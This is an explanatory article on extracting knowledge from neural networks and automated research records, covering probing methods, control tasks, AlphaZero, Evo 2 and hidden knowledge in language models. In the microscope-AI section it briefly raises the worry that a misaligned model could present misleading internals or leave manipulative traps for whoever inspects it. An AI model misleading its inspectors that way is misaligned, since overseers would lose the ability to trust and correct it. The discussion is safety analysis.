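# Recovering usable expertise from trained model weights and automated discovery records

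## What counts as recovering expertise

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that no person chose. An automated search is a program that proposes many solutions to a problem, tests them and keeps the results. Either can reach a level of skill that the people running it cannot explain. Recovering expertise means identifying what such a system has learned or found and putting it into a form that other people can use. For networks, this is mostly the work of interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the task is difficult because people specify how a network learns but have to discover afterwards what it has learned.

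### Weights, activations and records

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into h = f(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and f is the fixed function. The next layer takes h as its input. Training usually starts from random weights. A program repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed.

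The values of h are the *activations*, and they change with every input. A network stored on disk contains only the weights, so a researcher has to run it on an input to see activations. Many extraction methods use activations, so their results depend partly on which inputs the researcher thought to try.

A *discovery record* is whatever an automated search or research run leaves behind: programs, proofs, trial results, failures, notes, transcripts. An evolutionary program search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scorer picks which to build on, leaves mostly code and scores. Laboratory work leaves more varied records. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026) lists an archive with a data cache, source code for three predictors and two campaigns, calibration results, histories of the actions taken, saved copies of the trained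 models and the analysis notebooks. A discovery record can therefore contain trained weights, so the two sources overlap.

Kalinin also writes that he himself set the scientific objectives, the physical assumptions and the reward functions (the rules that score the software's choices). The code shows which reward functions he chose, but his reasons for choosing them and the alternatives he rejected may not be in any file.

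### Knowing without being able to tell

Polanyi (1962) gave the classic account of skill without explanation in *Tacit Knowing*, writing that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He started with a cyclist, who keeps her balance without knowing how and may even hold a wrong theory of it. She relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. If she turned her full attention to those acts, she could no longer ride properly. Polanyi found the same structure in medical diagnosis, where a textbook lists the symptoms but the student has to learn at the bedside what they look like in a patient.

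*Tacit expertise* is skill that shows in performance but that its holder has not stated, or cannot state. The difference between "has not" and "cannot" matters to anyone trying to extract that skill, and Polanyi did not think that tacit knowledge must stay hidden. He cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked. In work by Hefferline and his collaborators, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters observed the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical currents a million times.

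An observer with instruments can find what a performer cannot report. A researcher studying a network is in a similar but better position, since she can record every activation and alter any of them. Polanyi's reservation about motion studies also applies to networks. Such studies identify some of the acts that make up a skill, but a learner who has practised those acts separately must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

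Some of this expertise gets lost on paper. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. Although there was a considerable literature by then, nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. People succeeded through contact with a laboratory that already had a running laser, by visiting, telephoning or working there for a period. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and they failed.

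Harry Collins, a sociologist, explained one of the reasons decades later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Even a correct circuit diagram doesn't show how long a wire should be, so a builder with only the diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. Builders who had seen a working laser made a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

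The details that laboratories did share could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One receiving laboratory found this impossible. Another was completely successful with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, as was an American group that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

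This evidence has limits. Collins allows that someone might build the laser from publications, and that a new experimental field was probably unusually well suited to his thesis. Secrecy also explains part of the gap. A member of the laboratory that invented the laser told him that its articles always proved the thing had been done but never enabled anyone else to do it. Logs written by a machine have no page limit, and the machine has no career reason to withhold details.

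A second case helps distinguish the problems a fuller log would fix from those it would not. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported quality factors of up to 4 × 10⁸ in sapphire crystals. The quality factor measures how slowly a vibration dies away. Collins (2000) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999, when a Moscow physicist was working alongside a group in Glasgow. The Glasgow group learned from him to halve the pumping time on exploratory runs, hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, and keep varying the set-up for days after the readings had apparently settled. Collins sorts the knowledge such visits pass on into five kinds. The last column below applies his list to machine-made records, which were not his subject.

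| Kind of knowledge | Why a paper leaves it out | What an automated record changes |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author holds it back, or the journal lacks room | There is room for everything, though an owner can still withhold the log |
| Mismatched salience | Writer and reader attend to different variables | The value is probably in the log, among thousands of others |
| Ostensive | Only showing or pointing conveys it | Images and video recover some of it |
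| Unrecognised | The performer does it without realising that it matters | It survives only if a sensor or a line of code happened to capture it |
| Uncognizable | People do it with no access to how, as with speaking grammatically | Little: a log of fluent performance is still no statement of method |

Pumping time is a good example of mismatched salience. An automated laboratory would log it on every run, but a reader would still have no particular reason to look at it. More complete records help because they contain information that would otherwise be missing, though the reader still has to find it. They do little for the bottom two rows.

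Collins later went further, according to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book on tacit and explicit knowledge, arguing that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a society as a whole and that individuals draw on it. If that is right, some expertise is not fully present in any single expert, and it is unclear whether it could be fully present in a network trained on what experts wrote down. The laser and sapphire cases don't settle this, because the expertise that moved between those laboratories moved with one or two people.

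### Four levels of evidence

Claims to have extracted knowledge vary greatly in strength, but people tend to use the word "knows" for all of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists how to grade success among the questions the field has not yet answered well. The four levels below are this reference's own way of sorting claims, not an accepted standard.

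A hypothetical network predicts the water height in one harbour from the date and hour. It learns from years of tide-gauge readings and receives no information about the moon. Tidal range, the difference between high and low water, is greatest around new and full moon and smallest around the half-moons. If the network predicts well, it has probably learned to track something like the moon's phase.

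Information is *encoded* if somebody can decode it. A researcher runs the network on several thousand dates, stores the activations, and trains a probe, a small model that predicts the moon's phase from them. If the probe does well on fresh dates, the phase is encoded. This is weak evidence because the date fixes the phase, so a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate the phase itself from any activations that preserve the date. A probe might equally well recover the day of the week, which has no bearing on tides. Barez and colleagues, looking back on the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, call for care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

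*Used* means that changing the information changes the system's behaviour as predicted. The researcher takes a new-moon date and alters only the part of the activations that seems to carry the phase, so that it matches a half-moon. The predicted tidal range should shrink by about the difference between a new-moon tide and a half-moon tide. If the prediction doesn't change, the network is getting its answer some other way. If the output turns to nonsense, the edit broke something and the researcher has learned very little. She has to state the expected size of the change beforehand, because almost any edit will change something.

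*Portable* means that the knowledge works outside its source. Here it might take the form

R(d) ≈ R₀ + a · cos(2πd / 14.77)

where R is the tidal range, d the number of days since new moon, R₀ the average range, a half the difference between the largest and smallest ranges, and 14.77 days half a lunar month. Anyone can use this with the network switched off. It will do worse than the network, because real tides lag the moon and respond to other things as well, and an honest claim of portability gives the size of that loss.

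*Transferred* means that a new user, who can be a person or a machine, does better on unseen tasks than a matched control. For example, one group of trainee harbour pilots gets the formula, another spends the same hours with a table of past tides, and both forecast tides for dates that neither has seen. Without the second group, it would be unclear whether any improvement came from the formula or from the time spent thinking about tides.

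Reaching one level doesn't guarantee reaching the ones below it. Somebody could fit that cosine to the network's outputs without examining the network's internals. The formula would be portable, but we still wouldn't know what the network uses. The pilots could even learn well from a mistaken account of the network.

Discovery records fit the same scheme, but the steps take different amounts of work. Suppose the best program from an automated search over tide programs contains the constant 14.77. A reader can find the constant by reading the program, change it to 13 and rerun the scorer to see the score fall, and copy the line out. This might take an afternoon, while the corresponding work on a network could take months. Showing transfer takes no less work for a record than for a network, because both require new users and a control group.

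### Whether it is new

Sailors knew that the moon and the tides were linked long before anybody trained a network, so the harbour formula could pass at all four levels and still contain nothing that isn't already in an almanac. Novelty needs a separate check, against the literature and with people who know the subject.

Whether a finding is new also depends on whose knowledge it is compared with. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. The mathematics was already known, but its appearance in that network surprised people, so the finding was new only as a fact about networks.

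*Glyph* (2026) offers a less clear case from medicine. It describes a system that extracts concepts from models of clinical data and automatically interprets them. Among the concepts from radiology reports that had a significant link to future disease, 88.6% met the study's threshold for interpretability, a discrimination accuracy of at least 75%. At two outside sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations held up, which is decent evidence that the concepts are real and not specific to one hospital. But the study describes the high rate of interpretability as expected, because the concepts came from text that already stated the clinical findings explicitly. The percentages also don't show whether a concept's link to later disease is new to doctors.

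A recovered rule may be true only of the training data, which is worse than finding something already known. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher who extracted that rule faithfully would have recovered something the model encoded and used, but the rule would only describe how people photograph fish.

### Why anyone wants it

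Sharkey and colleagues give a scientific motive for recovering expertise. If a network outperforms every tool that people have designed for a scientific problem, they argue, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. They ask what a model that predicts protein structure might teach us about protein folding. The inference is not certain, since a network can also win by combining known facts more precisely than people do, or by relying on spurious cues, as when an image classifier identifies a fish by the fingers holding it. *Interpretability for Discovery*, a workshop on discovering novel knowledge in AI models, is scheduled for December 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

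A second motive for extracting expertise is teaching. In the best-known attempt, researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But people can also learn by watching a system perform, which takes almost no extra work. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019), Daniel Filan pointed out that Go players had already changed their view of corner openings by studying the moves and win probabilities that Go programs produced. As far as he knew, nobody had learned any Go by looking inside one. A method that looks inside the network ought to teach people more than they would learn by watching the system before anyone credits the method with their learning.

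The remaining motive comes from AI safety. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, favoured an idea called *microscope AI*. Hubinger wrote it up, and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate and credited Nick Cammarata with the term. Most worries about advanced AI concern agents, systems that take actions in the world. In the microscope proposal, developers instead train a model only to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. Hubinger reports that Olah liked to use Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from an ordinary tool. The tool produces translations, while a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the translator.

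The proposal needs at least three things to be true. First, training a powerful predictor has to be safer than training an agent. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought the safety came from the model not working out the downstream consequences of its own outputs, and he considered it an open question whether any training procedure reliably produces such a model. Second, people have to be able to read the result. Olah imagined something like running a compiler backwards, which would yield code perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the network and understandable. He expected models' concepts to get crisper up to about human-level performance and then grow increasingly alien. Third, reading models has to be useful enough that developers will forgo agents. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term performance competitiveness for whether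 the finished system would meet the uses people want advanced AI for. Olah thought microscopes would probably fail this test, and his hopes rested mainly on other benefits of interpretability. Hubinger replied that a coalition with a strong lead might stick with microscopes for quite some time.

Filan objected that the tools were too weak. He accepted that image models seemed to have roughly human concepts, but doubted that anyone understood how the networks built them, and he did not expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale. Olah had met similar doubts earlier, in the first discussion of Hubinger's post, and had replied partly by recalling that in 2013 many people thought it was impossible to really understand vision models. The evidence since that discussion supports Olah somewhat on science and much less on safety. Sharkey and colleagues list several cases of microscope AI, including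 one that found previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells. They also report that interpretability has produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in the real world, and that most scientists lack the combination of skills that microscope AI requires. The safety proposal requires reading a whole model, which is far more than extracting a handful of concepts.

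Extraction might also speed up AI development, and Hubinger concedes that it probably would. Byrnes distinguished understanding what a trained model has learned from understanding why an architecture or training method works well, and thought the second did most to advance capabilities. Olah agreed with the distinction but noted that many people expect the first to lead to the second. His example was a cluster of neurons in an image model that detects curved surfaces, which hints at where a designer might add capacity. In practice, he added, somebody else had tried a dozen architectural tweaks without understanding any of them and got much better results. The risk therefore seems to depend on what is extracted. An account of how training produces a skill could help AI developers a lot, whereas a formula for tides or a marker of disease helps them very little.

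The last objection is that a model might represent things in a way that misleads its readers, even without anything like intent. If developers reward a model during training for looking sensible through their interpretability tools, they select for that appearance, which may be misleading. Olah and his co-authors raised this danger in earlier work. Byrnes worried about an ambitious misaligned system that leaves manipulative traps on its hard drive for whoever inspects it. He half-joked about training the model under encryption in an underground bunker and cutting the power before anyone looked, and conceded that even this might not be enough. Another commenter suggested telling the model nothing about our universe, but Byrnes objected that it would then be no help with Alzheimer's disease.

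The objection matters more when the extracted claim is hard to test. A harbour master can check a tide formula against a gauge without trusting the network it came from. When the only real test takes decades or puts patients at risk, people have to rely on the representation itself, and a misleading one could do harm before anybody found out.

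## Testing what a model's activations encode

Probing is the standard way to test whether a network encodes a property. The harbour example used it to look for the moon's phase. The steps below probe a chess network for a simple property, whether the side to move has the bishop pair (one bishop on light squares and one on dark).

1. Write the property as a function of the input. Here c(x) = 1 if the side to move has both bishops, and 0 otherwise. Something vague like "a promising attack" has to become a rule or a set of human labels at this point, and whatever the probe finds later will concern that rule.
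2. Collect inputs and label them. Remove duplicates, and for a yes/no property take equal numbers of each answer. Otherwise a probe that always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time about something that occurs in 5% of positions.
3. Run the network on every input and save the activations h at each layer.
4. Fit a separate linear classifier to each layer:

   p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

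p is the estimated probability that the property holds, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the error in p, usually with a penalty such as λ Σ|wᵢ| that pushes most of the weights to zero. For a numerical property, leave out σ and use w · h + b as the prediction.
5. Score the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it. If the inputs come in families, such as positions from one game, put each whole family in either the training set or the test set.
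6. Repeat these steps with controls and compare the scores.

A linear probe is deliberately limited to computing a weighted sum of the activations, so its success suggests that the network had already done most of the computation needed to identify the property. The weight vector w is also a direction in activation space, and researchers often reuse it as a concept vector for the property.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

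McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran this procedure on a large scale. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. The researchers tested for concepts taken from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with explicit formulas for things like king safety and mobility, and added 116 of their own. They labelled positions from 100,000 human games, used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it, and probed all 20 blocks of the network at many points during a million training steps. Since they drew only about 160,000 positions from the 100,000 games, near-identical positions from one game can rarely have ended up in both the training and test sets.

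They scored numerical concepts with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always guesses the average gets 0.

The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that from 64,000 training steps onwards, probes on the later blocks predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. For many concepts, probe scores were low at every depth until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rose quickly with depth and levelled off around the tenth block. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and their accuracy kept rising with depth throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without the search program that normally surrounds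 it. A second training run, from different random weights, gave very similar results.

The probes predicted some concepts poorly, and scores for a few stayed near zero throughout. Many of the poorly predicted concepts involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty on the probe's weights may partly explain this. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so pawn concepts may draw on many activations, and the penalty forces the probe to ignore most of them. Stockfish's score for threats was also hard to predict, although probes did well on specific threats such as the chance to capture a queen. AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish, in which case the probe's low score reflects that difference rather than a gap in what the network encodes.

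In one case, the researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search plays the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for it. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

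### Why a high score can mislead

A network computes its activations from the board, and computation can lose information but cannot create it. Strictly speaking, every chess concept in the study was therefore already present in AlphaZero's input. McGrath and colleagues compare this to a picture with its pixels scrambled, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. A layer can make information easier to extract, but how easy depends on the probe. A powerful enough probe can compute a concept itself, even if the layer has not made it easier to extract.

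Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from what the activations encode. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, choosing among 45 tags, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. Then they built a *control task* that used the same tags but assigned one at random to each distinct word. Each word kept its tag everywhere, so "cat" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

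*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table compares linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can combine activations in more complicated ways. The control figures in the last two rows were calculated by subtracting selectivity from real-task accuracy.

| Probe | What it reads | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
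|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, far fewer hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained contextual layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP scores 97.3% on real tags, a tenth of a point above the linear probe, but it also scores 92.8% on nonsense tags, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity, but dropout, the most popular method at the time for restraining probes, lowered it to 4.1.

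The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picks up separate signs of "name" and "plural" and combines them itself. If so, the probe has added the combination, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something ELMo had learned.

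More complex probes are sometimes better than simpler ones. MLPs were the most accurate at finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity. The simpler probes seem unable to recover some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure. A low score from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't encode something, including information about pawns in AlphaZero.

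Selectivity can also mislead, because a high score on the control task can come from the representation as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) built the same kind of control task for a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation contains nothing useful for predicting random labels. But a word's vector usually does contain the word's identity, which determines its random tag. The table also shows this effect, with the same linear probe being less selective on ELMo's first layer, where words are probably easier to identify, than on its second.

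A control task should also match the shortcut that a probe is most likely to take. For parts of speech, the obvious shortcut is memorising words, but other data offer different ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning would recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state was. To control for this, the study shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so position alone cannot explain their performance. The average gain in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

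### Baselines

Researchers can check a probe with a control task, which changes the labels, or with a baseline, which replaces the activations. The easiest baseline is to fit the same probe to the raw input. For example, a probe can predict piece counts from AlphaZero's activations at every layer and every stage of training, but it can also predict them from the board, so its success is not evidence of what the network learned.

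The next baseline is the same network before training. Its random layers turn the input into thousands of new combinations, and some of these may happen to make a property easy to read. McGrath and colleagues' plots include both baselines, since they start at layer zero (the input) and at training step zero (random weights). Most of the interesting concepts scored low on both. The researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

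In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's trained second layer and 96.3% on an untrained baseline, in which the layers that take in context were left random. On accuracy alone, training appears to have added almost nothing. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the baseline, which suggests that the probe relies less on memorised words to reach similar accuracy on the trained layer. Selectivity also needs to be compared with a baseline. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but the baseline's score of 20.6 is fairly high even though its contextual layers had learned nothing.

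The baseline researchers most often omit is input similarity. A network usually gives similar inputs similar activations, so if similar inputs also tend to share the property, a probe will succeed on any representation that keeps them together. Researchers can check for this by measuring similarity directly from the inputs and testing how well it predicts the property.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

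Evolutionary relatedness is especially hard to probe for because relatives have similar DNA. The model Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from across the living world. Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, reports in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) that the model's activations contain a map of how bacterial species are related.

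Goodfire took more than 2,400 species from a public database whose family tree is based on differences in 120 marker genes. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them. For each species, the researchers sampled random stretches of 4,000 letters covering about 5% of the genome, ran Evo 2 on them, and recorded the activations at layer 24 of 32. They averaged these over the last 2,000 letters of every stretch, so that the model always had some context, to get one vector per species.

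They then measured distance in two ways. First they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, by the angle between their vectors, and found the shortest path between any two species along these links. Path length rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except at the very largest distances, which nearly all involved one unusual order of bacteria, the Mycoplasmatales. Next they trained a linear map from the activations to 10 dimensions so that similarity in the smaller space would match evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in training, and about 0.9 when they held out whole branches of the tree, about 20% of species at a time. Holding out whole branches is a much better test than holding out random species, which would mostly have close relatives in the training set.

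The objection is that you could get something like this with no model at all. Suppose that evolution only ever swaps single letters and that the genomes line up position by position. Write each genome as a long vector with four slots per position, and put a 1 in the slot for the letter that is there. If two genomes x and y differ at k positions, then

‖x − y‖² = 2k

If mutations build up steadily and rarely hit the same position twice, k is proportional to evolutionary distance. Projecting these vectors onto a modest number of random directions roughly preserves the distances between them. This would give us a low-dimensional "map of evolution" from a representation that has nothing to do with evolution and involved no learning.

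Goodfire anticipated part of this problem, so it sampled random stretches of DNA independently for each species. If each sample covers 5% of a genome, only about 5% of the letters sampled from one species will have counterparts in another species' sample. The comparison is therefore mostly between unrelated pieces of DNA, and letter-by-letter similarity cannot explain much of the result.

Averaging over random stretches preserves anything that is the same throughout a genome. Species differ in the proportion of the letters G and C, in which of several equivalent three-letter codons they use most, and in how often short combinations of letters occur. Related species tend to share these patterns. Goodfire acknowledges this, calling the patterns a genomic "style", and reports that counts of combinations of up to four letters predict the positions of species in the 10-dimensional space with a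 correlation of about 0.9. There are only 340 such combinations (4 + 16 + 64 + 256), so most of the map can be predicted from a table that a short script could compute from the genomes.

The control resolves the narrow version of the objection but not the broader one. Evo 2 may still encode something about ancestry beyond composition, since 0.9 is less than 1. To test this, one could train the same kind of linear map on the 340 counts, hold out the same branches, and see whether it also reaches 0.9. An untrained copy of Evo 2 should go through the same procedure. Goodfire reports neither comparison. It would also help to test species whose composition and ancestry disagree, such as distant relatives with similar proportions of G and C, and see whether the map follows composition or ancestry. Until somebody runs these tests, it is safer to claim that Evo 2 encodes genomic patterns shared by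 related species than that it encodes the tree of life.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the result in four and a half days on a single graphics card, with 2,458 species. It found a much weaker pattern. The correlation was 0.379 for path length, against Goodfire's 0.78, and 0.504 for the 10-dimensional map, against 0.98. Both map figures come from species used in the fit (the write-up mistakes 0.98 for a held-out result), so a stricter test does not explain that gap. The replicators suspect their choice of species, which came from three files of the training data. They also mention using five samples per genome. At 4,000 letters each, these total 20,000 letters, far less than 5% of a typical bacterial genome, and averaging so few samples would give noisier vectors. I would not give much weight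 to a rushed replication with known problems, but it is the only independent check among these results.

Evo 2 may have learned this map partly from explicit taxonomic labels. Brixi and colleagues write that the model learns "from DNA sequence alone", but according to the replication, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, the data for the later phase of training contain tags that spell out each species' classification, one every 131,000 letters. Predicting sequences well also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned ancestry. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees despite doing well on standard tasks. That evidence is indirect because it concerns protein models, and the paper introduces a competing model.

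### Decodable information and used information

If Goodfire's map held up against every baseline in further tests, we would know that Evo 2 encodes relatedness, but not whether it uses that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this distinction one of their five principles for drawing conclusions about networks. They point to neuroscience, where experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. They also cite work on language in which networks encoded properties that their task did not require, and probe accuracy did not reliably track how much a property mattered to the network's behaviour.

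McGrath and colleagues tried to test more directly whether AlphaZero uses human concepts by predicting its evaluation of a position from them. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The piece values this method assigned also converged on roughly those taught in chess books. These results are still correlations, and they would be the same if AlphaZero relied on something that merely correlates with king safety.

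Some evidence for Evo 2 comes from its behaviour. Most organisms use the same three codons to mark the end of a protein, but some groups use fewer. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's predictions reflected these differences, though for ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, the model needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context to get them right. Evo 2 evidently infers something about the kind of organism from the surrounding DNA. These results don't show whether it does so through the 10 dimensions that Goodfire found.

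To answer that question, someone could shift a sequence's position on the map towards a species with different codon preferences and check whether Evo 2's predictions shift towards those codons. As in the harbour example, the edit might simply break the network, a risk McGrath and colleagues also point out. Hu and colleagues add that even a successful intervention shows only that a component matters, not what it computes. Learning exactly how Evo 2 uses its map would be learning about the model, and biologists would still need independent data to find out whether they had also learned anything about bacteria.

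## Measuring what a language model knows but does not say

People can ask a language model questions in English, which they can't do with AlphaZero or Evo 2. Asking takes very little effort, so it is the baseline that any internal method has to beat. If a probe finds a fact that the model would have given in reply to a plain question, the probe has recovered nothing that users couldn't already get.

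Some ways of asking reveal much more of what a model knows than others, so a fair baseline uses whichever method works best. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. A researcher can also sample many answers and take the most common one, or multiply the token probabilities to find how likely the model is to write a particular answer. She can also show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of the reply "True", a score called P(True).

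### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure what a model knows by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They collect both kinds of answer to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count how often the right one scores higher:

K = (pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (all pairs)

Here q is the question, a is a right answer, b is a wrong one, and S is any method of scoring answers with the model. Ties count as failures. K measures external knowledge if S uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge if S uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal K is significantly higher than its highest external K.

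Suppose the question is which shipyard built an imaginary ferry, and the correct answer is Hallam. Pairing each of three acceptable wordings of that answer with each of four wrong shipyards gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwick | No | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Hallam | Yes | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
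| Vane | No | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Hallam & Sons | Yes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Dunmore | No | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Pell | No | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Hallam Shipyard | Yes | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **5 of 12** | **9 of 12** | **11 of 12** |

Output probability ranks "Hallam" above Vane, Dunmore and Pell, "Hallam & Sons" above Dunmore and Pell, and "Hallam Shipyard" above none of the wrong answers, so it gets 5 pairs right. The probe gets 11 right, which is 120% more than output probability but only 22% more than P(True), which gets 9. The measured gap between what the model knows and what it says therefore depends heavily on how well the researcher questions the model.

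The study used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. A larger model from another family graded the answers. The probe was a linear classifier that read the activations for a question and a candidate answer together. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. If they had included questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

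The probe beat every way of asking in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. P(True) was always the best way of asking, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it.

The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) used a prompt and no training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. The gap could narrow with a better prompt or widen with a better probe. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters because the sampling takes a lot of compute, so the 40% figure may not apply to much larger models.

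One of the study's examples shows how little it can take to count as knowledge. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. When the researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, it gave "BMW" an output probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it ordered all 8 right-wrong pairs correctly. However, it scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080. As a yes/no classifier with a threshold of one half, the probe would have rejected every answer on the list.

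For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. This would rarely happen by chance, since the questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidate answers on average. But the correct answers inserted among the candidates came from a database, so they may have differed in style from those the model wrote. The probe could have learned that difference in training, where the right answers all matched the database's wording and the wrong ones came from a sampling setting that makes output more random. A good control would be to insert the correct answer to a different question and check that the probe ranks it low.

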